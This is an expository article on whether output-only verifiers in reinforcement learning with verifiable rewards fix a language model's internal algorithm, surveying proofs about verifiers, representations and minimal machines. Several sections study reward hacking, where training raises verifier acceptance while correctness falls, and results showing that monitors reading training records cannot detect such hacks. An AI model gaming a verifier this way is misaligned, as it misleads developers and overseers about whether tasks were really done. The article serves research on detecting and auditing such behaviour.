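# Do verifiers that check only outputs determine a model's internal algorithm?

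## What an output verifier checks and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each of a language model's outputs, and training makes accepted outputs more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers with little computation and no human labels. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models. RLVR became widely known a few months later, when DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

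An output verifier checks only the text a model has written, not the activity inside the network that produced it. Two models can therefore earn the same reward while computing their outputs in different ways. We need both mathematics and experiments to work out how much these computations can differ and what determines which one a model uses.

### The main kinds of verifier

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, write this as a formula in which a program earns 1 if it returns the expected output Oⱼ on test input Iⱼ for every j from 1 to m, and 0 otherwise. One failed test proves that the program is wrong, provided the test itself is right, but passing all m tests shows only that none of them exposed an error.

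Answer matching compares a response's final answer with a stored reference. For a collection of school-level word problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known solution; the working before that number doesn't affect the score. Such matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected notation, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite measurements on mathematics problems in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers rejected between 7% and 14% of all correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that these rejections harm training because they penalise the model for behaviour that deserved a reward.

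A proof checker goes further and examines every step of a written proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is the best-known example. A person or a model builds a Lean proof with tactics, which are small commands that each advance the argument. Lean turns them into a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and a small core program called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks what the tactic produced. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used this kind of feedback to learn to prove theorems.

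*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". That is fair for the formal statement being checked, but not for the problem that somebody meant to pose. As Gupta and Joshi note, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a badly translated statement may have an easy proof. Even with a correct translation, Lean checks only the steps in the output, and a proof term contains no record of how a network came to write them.

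### How training uses the verdicts

*ReSyn* (2026) and most other accounts of RLVR describe the same loop:

1. Draw a question from the training set and sample several outputs from the model.
2. Run the verifier on each output and score it 1 or 0.
3. Compare each score with the average for that question.
4. Change the model's weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, then start again with a new question.

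*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 outputs for each question. Suppose the verifier scores four of them 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 for each accepted output and about −0.6 for each rejected one. These numbers set the direction and size of the update. All four accepted outputs get the same +1.7, whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. If the verifier accepts all 16 outputs or none, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

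The quantity that this loop pushes upward is the expected acceptance rate:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a question from the training distribution, y is an output the model samples in response, and R(x, y) is the verifier's score. Because R is either 0 or 1, its average equals the probability that the verifier accepts. Practical recipes add terms. *Tulu 3* subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their values at the start of training, and DeepSeek-AI adds a second reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Both additions still depend only on outputs and their probabilities.

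This limited signal can greatly improve performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The reward did not constrain the content of its reasoning.

### Four gaps between acceptance and internals

Going from "the verifier accepted these outputs" to "the network computes in this way" requires four separate inferences, and each can fail while the others hold. A small task shows all four. A model has to write a program that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so that n = 4 gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The test suite checks only that n = 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 3 and 6. Each of the programs below passes.

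| Program | n = 1, 2, 3 | n = 4 | n = 101 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 5151 | adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n |
| Formula | 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 5151 | computes n(n+1)/2 |
| Lookup table | 1, 3, 6 | 10 | no entry | returns a stored sum, for n up to 100 |
| Wrong program | 1, 3, 6 | 16 | 975351 | computes n(n+1)/2 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) |

#### From accepted outputs to correct outputs

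The wrong program passes because its extra term is zero at every tested value. Multiplying that term by 2, 3 or any larger whole number gives another wrong program that passes, so there are infinitely many. A fourth test at n = 4 would reject all of these, but multiplying their extra terms by (n−4) gives infinitely many wrong programs that pass all four tests. Each of these programs is an accepted error, meaning an output that the verifier passes although it fails the intended task.

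*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides all outputs into correct outputs, errors the verifier accepts and errors it rejects, assuming that it never rejects a correct output. The objective, the expected acceptance rate, is then the probability of a correct output plus the probability of an accepted error. A model with 60% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors scores 0.7, and so does a model with 10% correct outputs and 60% accepted errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when training gains reward through outputs that do not do the intended task.

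Wrong outputs often pass a verifier even before training has rewarded a model for producing them. Xu and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write programs for three coding benchmarks and checked the ones that passed the public tests. Between 20% and 67% of those programs were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model.

#### From tested inputs to the whole function

The network could instead compute the sum itself. It would receive n and reply with a number, which an answer matcher would check against the correct sums for n from 1 to 100. The programs in the table would then represent what the network might be doing internally. This change matters because a model that writes a program need not use that program's algorithm to write it. For example, a language model can write n(n+1)/2 from memory without adding anything.

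This matcher accepts only correct answers, and the loop, the formula and the lookup table all score perfectly. At n = 101 the table has no entry, while the loop and the formula still work. A mathematical function is the full mapping from inputs to outputs, and a perfect score on 100 inputs establishes only 100 of its values. The gap between checked inputs and possible inputs is wider for a language model. *Tulu 3* trained on roughly 30,000 prompts with verifiers, and users may type anything.

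#### From the function to the algorithm

If n never exceeds 100, the loop, the formula and the table all return the same sums, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. They are still different algorithms because they take different steps. At n = 100, the loop performs about a hundred additions, the formula performs one addition, one multiplication and one halving, and the table performs a single retrieval.

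Cognitive science has long worked with this distinction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. The paper draws a comparison with birds, which all face the same aerodynamics but fly with different patterns of flapping and soaring.

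*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two four-unit networks that have the same output probabilities for every input when the output is read two steps later. In one network, the input reaches the output through all the other units, while in the other it travels along a single path. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

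People disagree about what counts as the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use either remainders or repeated subtraction. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, observe that this difference can vanish on a simple enough machine, where the natural way to find a remainder is to subtract repeatedly. They conclude that no precise rule sorts programs into "same algorithm" and "different algorithm" as people use those words. A 2025 work with the same main title proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of distance between programs. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm therefore needs a stated level of detail before anyone can test it.

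#### From the algorithm to its representation

A loop that adds numbers has to store a running total. It can store the total in binary, in decimal or as tally marks without changing the sequence of additions. In a network, the total might be encoded in the activity of one unit or spread over hundreds. The pattern of activity that encodes an input or an intermediate result is its representation. Marr's scheme puts representation and algorithm on one level, but it helps to distinguish them because two networks can carry out the same steps using different representations.

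He and colleagues describe a case that seems to be of this type. They trained 30 recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones and report at each step whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of selected units from a run on one string into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the answer follow the copied activity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In each network, these units carry the running odd-or-even value. This suggests that the networks share an algorithm but encode the value differently, although the unit counts alone cannot rule out that their steps also differ.

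### Few solutions, or many and a bias

One view is that hard tasks close most of these gaps by themselves. If the sum task is extended to n = 1,000,000, a small network can't store the lookup table. If the network is also limited to ten arithmetic operations, it can't run the loop either, which leaves the formula and close variants of it. On this view, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so models that succeed at enough of them should come to resemble each other internally, whoever trained them. Some theorems state exact conditions under which this argument holds.

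The opposing view is that many solutions remain even then, and that inductive bias determines which of them training produces. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution rather than another with the same reward. Even the formula can be computed in several ways: multiply n by n+1 and halve the product, halve whichever of the two is even and then multiply, or add half of n² to half of n. A model with billions of weights may also have room for the million-entry table, or for several methods side by side. Possible sources of bias include the network's architecture, its starting weights and a general tendency toward simple solutions. Sampling in RLVR is another source, because a method that never produces a sampled output is never rewarded. How the model behaves before reinforcement learning therefore influences which of the acceptable solutions training strengthens.

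Designers can also build a preference into the task. Hubert and colleagues deducted one point for every tactic AlphaProof applied, so shorter valid proofs scored higher. Under an accept-or-reject reward, any preference for short proofs would have to come from the bias.

Agreement between models does not show that the task determined their internal algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) starts from the premise that training constrains behaviour and generally leaves its internal realisation open, and reports four settings in which models with the same function converged on a compact shared mechanism. The task may have forced that mechanism, but models with similar designs and training methods also share biases that would lead them to agree. Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. If the internals stay the same when researchers keep the task and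 change the architecture or training method, the task explains them. If the internals change, bias at least partly determined them. The answer can also differ by level, because a task may settle the function and perhaps the broad algorithm while the representation varies freely.

### Why interpretability depends on the answer

Interpretability research examines a network's internals to work out how it computes. This work is slow, so researchers usually study one model in detail and hope that the findings apply to others, which they do to the extent that the models have similar internals.

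He et al. studied six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task in which the model must pick the right name to finish a sentence. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In five of them, which shared a training recipe and differed only in the random seed, two attention heads (components that move information between words) were enough to carry the answer. GPT-2 small itself needed three. A researcher who found that two heads were enough in one of the five, and assumed the same of the rest, would have been right about the other four but wrong about GPT-2 small. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

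*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. Safety audits need the same information. If models with and without a harmful mechanism could both have produced the same long record of accepted outputs, an auditor cannot tell from that record whether a model has the mechanism. The auditor also can't clear one model by inspecting another's internals unless the two work alike.

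## Proofs that output feedback leaves the source of an output open

Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors spread during training and what anyone can learn about them from the training record. Other proofs show how far the internals of networks with identical outputs can differ.

### How correctness can fall while reward rises

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and let q be the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, then

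probability of a correct output = p(1 − q)

The expected reward is p, so q has no effect on it. Suppose training raises the acceptance rate p from 60% to 70% while q, the hacked share of accepted outputs, rises from 10% to 30%. A developer who watches only the reward sees a ten-point improvement, even though correct outputs fall from 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and accepted errors rise from 6% to 21%.

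Moya and colleagues study this with gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in whatever direction raises the acceptance rate fastest. Their Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because errors make up more of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs overall. In the example, using values halfway between start and finish, the loss is 0.65 × 0.20 = 13 points and the gain is 0.80 × 0.10 = 8 points, so correctness falls by five points.

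Applying the product rule to p(1 − q) gives the inequality. Under gradient flow, the weights move only when the reward is rising. Correctness can change only when the weights move, so any fall in correctness happens while the reward is rising.

### Why the hacked share grows

The reward doesn't favour errors over correct outputs, but training can still shift toward errors because the same weights produce both. Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for this. Call correct outputs G, accepted errors H and rejected outputs N. For each group, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction of weight change that raises that log-probability fastest. If all three groups have some probability, the hacked share grows exactly when

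(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the weight changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour errors over correct outputs. For example, a model might learn to pay closer attention to the sample tests in a prompt. That would help it write correct programs, but it might help even more with writing programs that simply return the listed answers. Leakage can also be negative, which suppresses errors.

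The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so for fixed directions, the errors affect the update more as they become more common. The paper derives the condition by tracking the ratio of errors to correct outputs and writing the update as a weighted mix of the three directions.

The paper tests the condition in a simulated choice problem with eight prompts and 48 possible outputs per prompt. Acceptance starts at two thirds. The table gives the two terms at the start of training.

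| Starting hacked share | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | falls |

In the middle row, the hacked share grows from the beginning, but correctness falls only once the loss from that growth exceeds the gain from rising acceptance. The researchers then kept the 30% start and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. With leakage at −3, correctness rose throughout, but with leakage at +1 it rose briefly and then began to fall. The verifier's verdicts were the same in all these runs. The differences came from the starting probabilities and how the outputs shared weights, which are properties of the model, not the verifier.

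The condition applies only to the current weights. Since the three directions change during training, a hacked share that is growing now may shrink later.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training run cannot guarantee that a developer will find accepted errors. This holds even if the developer has a record of every prompt, output and verdict, and of the model's weights, probabilities and gradients at each step.

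The sum task from the previous section shows why. Suppose one developer wants a program for the sum and another wants a program for the sum plus (n−1)(n−2)(n−3). Both use the same three tests, on which the two programs agree. If they start from the same model and make the same random choices, their training runs sample the same programs, receive the same verdicts and make the same updates at every step, even though the developers disagree about which programs are correct.

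Three results follow from this kind of comparison:

- **Detection (Proposition 4.1).** Compare a case in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are errors. The records have the same distribution, so a monitor that raises an alarm in 80% of runs with errors also raises one in 80% of runs without them.
- **Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Take a case with both correct outputs and accepted errors, and swap the two labels on every accepted output. Both versions contain errors, so knowing that errors exist doesn't help. Whatever the monitor guesses about a particular output is wrong in one version, which means that its error probability is at least one half in at least one of them.
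- **Selective control (Proposition 4.3).** After the same swap, any update that makes errors less likely in one version makes correct outputs less likely in the other. No method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct outputs in both.

The third result covers a common penalty, used in *Tulu 3*, for moving away from the starting model. It limits how far the model moves, but not in which direction. If the average KL divergence from the starting model (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is 0.02, the probability of accepted errors can differ from its starting value by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is much more useful if the starting model rarely made such errors than if it often did.

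These are worst-case results. The proofs include the prompt in the record but assume nothing about what it means. Anyone who understands a request for "the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n" can reject the program with the extra term. The paper acknowledges that knowledge of the task can rule out the labellings the proofs depend on. Monitors may therefore work well in practice, but they need some information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

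The same limit applies to interpretability, since the record includes the weights. An inspector might discover that a network compares each input with stored test cases, but could not conclude that its outputs are errors without knowing what the developer wanted.

The analysis also assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct output. The theorems don't cover a developer who adds tests partway through training, because those tests supply new information. Answer matchers often reject correct answers, but this doesn't help the monitor. Allowing wrong rejections only adds to the possible labellings, so the impossibility results still hold. The results about growth need more care, because total correctness then includes correct outputs that earn no reward.

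### What audits add

The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted outputs by checking whether they are really correct. Each audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with it. Moya and colleagues use the audits to adjust the weights so that the audited errors become less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would change the growth of acceptance. Because every accepted output is either correct or an error, any probability this correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs.

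Theorem 5.1 states that errors become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever the correction outweighs the push toward errors from the verifier's reward. It assumes that the audits cover every error the model could produce, which is unrealistic for a language model. Partial audits can still work if reducing the audited errors also reduces the others.

The researchers tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task that involved replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Since every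 prompt offered the same kind of shortcut, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs was probably more informative here than it would be on varied programming tasks.

### Changing the internals without changing the outputs

Perfect audits would settle which outputs are correct, but not how the network computes them. The simplest proof of this uses a network with two linear layers, which only multiply and add. The first layer's weights W₁ turn an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and the second layer's weights W₂ turn that activity into the output. Now take any invertible matrix Q and insert it between the layers together with its inverse:

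W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the output is the same for every input. The hidden activity has changed from W₁x to QW₁x.

Suppose the network adds two numbers. In the original version, the first layer copies the numbers into two hidden units and the second layer adds them. The new version applies the matrix Q, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), to the hidden activity, so the first hidden unit holds the sum and the second holds the second number. Its output layer reads only the first unit. For the inputs 3 and 4, the hidden activity is (3, 4) in the original and (7, 4) in the new version, and both output 7. There are infinitely many choices of Q, and a verifier that reads only the output rewards all the resulting networks equally.

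Researchers disagree about whether such a change matters, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks. Raghu and colleagues argued that a comparison should ignore invertible linear changes because the next linear layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to these changes, and that ignoring them can make very different representations count as equivalent. They preferred to ignore only rotations, reflections and similar changes that preserve distances and angles. In the example above, Q moved the addition from the second layer to the first, which anyone who wants to know where a network performs a step would count as a difference.

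### Which solutions leave the representation free

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data, provided its hidden layer is wide enough. The paper distinguishes four types of solution. In the table, "smallest" refers to the sum of squared entries.

| Solution type | Requirement beyond fitting the data | Hidden representation |
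|---|---|---|
| General linear | none | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | smallest overall map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | smallest hidden activity plus second-layer weights | unique up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | smallest weights across both layers | unique up to rotation and reflection |

To show how free the first two types are, the researchers used a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, outline an elephant. The similarities between those representations carry no information about the hierarchy.

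For the two minimum-norm types, the training data alone determine how similar any two items' representations are, but these similarities generally differ between the types. Minimum representation-norm solutions reflect the hierarchy, while minimum weight-norm solutions mix it with similarities between the inputs. The task therefore determines the representation only if we also specify what the network should minimise.

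Braun and colleagues prove that in these networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise favours a representation that matches the task. Both depend only on the overall map W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged.

Noise in the weights is different. Hidden activity multiplies any error in the second layer's weights, and the second layer's weights multiply any error that arises in the first. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

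‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs. For the two adding networks and the single input (3, 4), this sum is 25 + 2 = 27 in the original and 65 + 1 = 66 in the new version. Noise would disrupt the second network more, although the two have identical outputs without it. The weights that make the sum as small as possible are the minimum representation-norm solutions, which is why robustness to this kind of noise restricts the representation.

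An output check could therefore favour some representations if noise disturbed the weights during training, because the disturbance would show up in the outputs. That preference would come from the noise rather than the task. Braun and colleagues likewise call the pressure toward low-norm solutions an inductive bias. Their theorems describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds.

Networks used in practice are nonlinear, and nobody has a comparable description of all their solutions, but some changes still preserve their outputs exactly. In a network with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. So does duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. The researchers trained such a network to recognise handwritten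 digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its prediction for each training image stayed the same.

### Lookup tables and the argument from size

These weight changes keep the network's overall structure, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block replaces the whole method. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what both sides have typed so far and types its next line from it. Its replies are sensible whatever the other person says, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that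 produces it.

Philosophers have disputed the verdict about intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that an automatic procedure might turn an intelligent program into such a lookup table, and that anyone who grants mental states to the program should then grant them to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows this. The gap between function and algorithm doesn't depend on this dispute.

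Block also considers the more practical objection that the table could never exist. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the table only needs to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

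That answer doesn't help with trained networks, which have to fit in a computer. A table of all products of two ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ entries. A model with a trillion weights has only one weight for every hundred million entries, so it can't store the table. Long multiplication needs only 100 single-digit products and some additions. If a model of this size multiplies every pair correctly, it must be doing some calculation.

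This is a good argument, but it requires more than a perfect training reward. If the verifier checks only a million pairs, a table of those pairs earns full reward, though tests on fresh random pairs would almost certainly expose it. The argument also relies on knowing the network's size, which its outputs don't reveal. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids explosive growth in search. He replies that such a limit is already a condition on internal processing.

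Ruling out the full table still leaves many methods. A network could split each ten-digit number into five two-digit blocks, look up the 25 products of those blocks in a table of 10,000 entries, append the right number of zeros to each product, and add the results. It could also use long multiplication. Some theorems narrow the choice further by requiring a minimal solution, which has no redundant parts.

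## Proofs that demanding tasks force similar internals

### The smallest machine for a task

The oldest theorems about minimal solutions concern finite automata, which Edward Moore and others studied in the 1950s. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. It starts in one, moves between them by fixed rules as it reads each input symbol, and gives an output that depends on its current state.

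Two different automata can report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. The other counts the ones modulo 4, moving through the states 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and reports "odd" in states 1 and 3. The two machines give the same answer for every string, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

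The Myhill–Nerode theorem identifies what all machines that solve the same task correctly have in common. Two strings are equivalent if they have the same correct answer and still do no matter what symbols we add to the end of both. If the task is parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), "1" and "111" are equivalent, but "1" and "11" are not. A correct machine must be in different states after reading two strings that aren't equivalent, since otherwise it would answer identically from then on. Parity sorts all strings into two groups, so it takes at least two states. A minimal machine has exactly one state per group, and any two minimal machines for the same task differ only in the names of their states.

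Complete input-output behaviour therefore determines the minimal machine, but it only constrains the machine that somebody built. Merging states 0 and 2 of the counter, and states 1 and 3, produces the two-state machine, and merging states in a similar way reduces any correct automaton to it once we drop the states it can never reach. The state always contains the parity, possibly with extra information. The same reasoning applies to the recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained on this task, so each has to carry the parity, however many units it uses.

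A verifier tests only some strings, but that can be enough if we know how many states the machine has. If a machine with at most four states gives the right parity for all 31 strings of up to four symbols, it is right for every string. Shorter strings wouldn't be enough, because a four-state machine can count three ones correctly and go wrong on the fourth. In general, if machines with a and b states disagree about parity, they disagree on some string of at most a + b − 2 symbols. For a network with 100 bits of memory, which can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, this guarantee would require testing strings of up to about 10³⁰ symbols.

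### Random machines and approximate copies

Two trained networks rarely behave identically. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) investigates whether the minimal machine is still unique when behaviours are only similar. Like an automaton, a transducer takes inputs and produces outputs, but it may choose its next state and output at random.

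Without further restrictions, even identical behaviour doesn't determine a unique transducer, because some behaviours have several minimal transducers that merging states can't turn into one another. Cifuentes proves that tolerating small errors doesn't solve this problem, because the possible transducers for some simple behaviours remain structurally far apart.

Uniqueness does hold for two narrower types of transducer. In a predictive transducer, the current state gives no more information about the future than the past inputs and outputs do. In a linear transducer, the state is a vector that each step transforms linearly. Minimal linear transducers are unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as the one given by the matrix Q in the previous section.

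For linear transducers, Cifuentes proves that if a minimal transducer's behaviour is within a small distance ε of a target behaviour, its states map onto those of the target's minimal transducer with error at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the target, which must have a finite-dimensional linear transducer. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under an extra condition on how distinguishable their states are. To apply either result to a neural network, we must assume the network contains such a transducer. Earlier experiments found signs of predictive transducers in hidden activity, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that found a linear one.

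### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Other theorems assume competence instead of complete behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made of up to n steps, including choices between alternative sequences. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

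Their Theorem 1 states that anyone who can query this agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent must either press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right button and then have it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the k at which it switches gives the 70%. For goals of 201 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the formula limits the error in the estimated probability to about 0.05.

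The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the probabilities could be recovered. The researchers still recovered them with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

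These agents always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments they only partly observe. The limit of one half makes sense because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success on these goals, and its choices would reveal nothing.

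Richens and colleagues show that an agent "contains" a model of its environment by extracting the model from the agent's choices, not from its internal activity. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The procedure would extract the same model from an agent that simulates the environment and from a huge lookup table that makes the same choices. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's input-output function encodes information about the environment, but not which algorithm computes that function.

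Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives a conclusion about memory, which is closer to a statement about internals. The agent sees a history of observations and bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success probability that it loses. If the event has probability p, let m = |p − ½|. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w then has

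regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

A bet is clear-cut if p is at least 75% or at most 25%. A wrong clear-cut bet loses at least two thirds of the achievable success, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can make such bets wrongly in at most 3% of all cases. If the correct bets after two histories are clear-cut and opposite, but both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent must bet the same way after both. Its average regret over the two is then at least one third. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes most such histories.

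The bets determine how much more the memory must hold. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting doesn't generally reveal the probabilities, because an event with a 60% chance and one with a 90% chance call for the same bet. The probabilities can be recovered if the agent must also choose between the event and lotteries with known chances. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

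Nayebi's Corollary 5 resembles the theorem about minimal automata. If two agents' regret approaches zero on the same bets, an invertible recoding can translate between their memories under two conditions, at least for the histories that the evaluation covers. First, the tests must be varied enough to separate every pair of histories that differ in their clear-cut bets. Second, the memories must be minimal, meaning they hold only the distinctions that the clear-cut bets require. An agent with the modulo-4 counter as its memory would bet perfectly on parity but violate the second condition.

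These theorems are compatible with accept-or-reject rewards, because each goal or bet either succeeds or fails. Their conclusions depend on the range of goals. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is also of little use for a model that writes a whole proof in one response. If the state is the text so far, each new token just extends it, so there are no uncertain transitions to learn. The text also never returns to an earlier state, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem better fits a coding agent that runs commands and reacts to the results, although such an agent sees only part of the computer's state.

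### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

An invertible recoding can be extremely complicated, so two memories that match in Nayebi's sense may still look nothing alike. Researchers studying contravariance look for simpler correspondences. Cao and Yamins (2021) introduced the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. It is the idea from the first section that harder tasks have fewer and therefore more similar solutions. They wanted to explain why networks trained on tasks such as recognising images develop activity that resembles brain recordings. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a broader claim about models trained on different tasks.

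Cao and Yamins made this argument informally. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into theorems, using two definitions of similarity. Both definitions compare the values that the units in a layer receive before applying their nonlinear function.

- **Weak alignment:** a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's values into the other's for every input in the task, without losing information.
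- **Strong alignment:** each unit in one network matches a particular unit in the other, up to a change of scale.

Strong alignment is much more demanding than weak alignment. In the previous section, the matrix Q changed the hidden values of an adding network from (x, y) to (x + y, y) without changing its output. The original and changed networks are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned.

That network was linear. Suppose instead its hidden units are rectified linear units, which output zero for negative values. For the inputs −3 and 4, the original's hidden units output 0 and 4, which sum to 4. In the altered version, the unit that the output layer reads receives −3 + 4 = 1, so the network outputs 1. An output check can now distinguish the two versions, but only if the task includes such inputs. If all inputs are positive, the units behave linearly and Q is as unconstrained as before.

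Yamins and Nayebi call a rectified linear unit "used" if the task's inputs drive its value both above and below zero and the next layer reads its output. They measure a task's difficulty by a budget, m, which is the smallest number of used units in a given layer with which any network of the chosen architecture can solve the task to the required accuracy. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and at the next one, and both meet some technical conditions on their used units, then

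AxisAlign ≥ m/d

Here AxisAlign is the fraction of the first network's units in that layer that have a matching unit in the other network, and d is the number of units in the layer. If every solution must use at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units match one for one.

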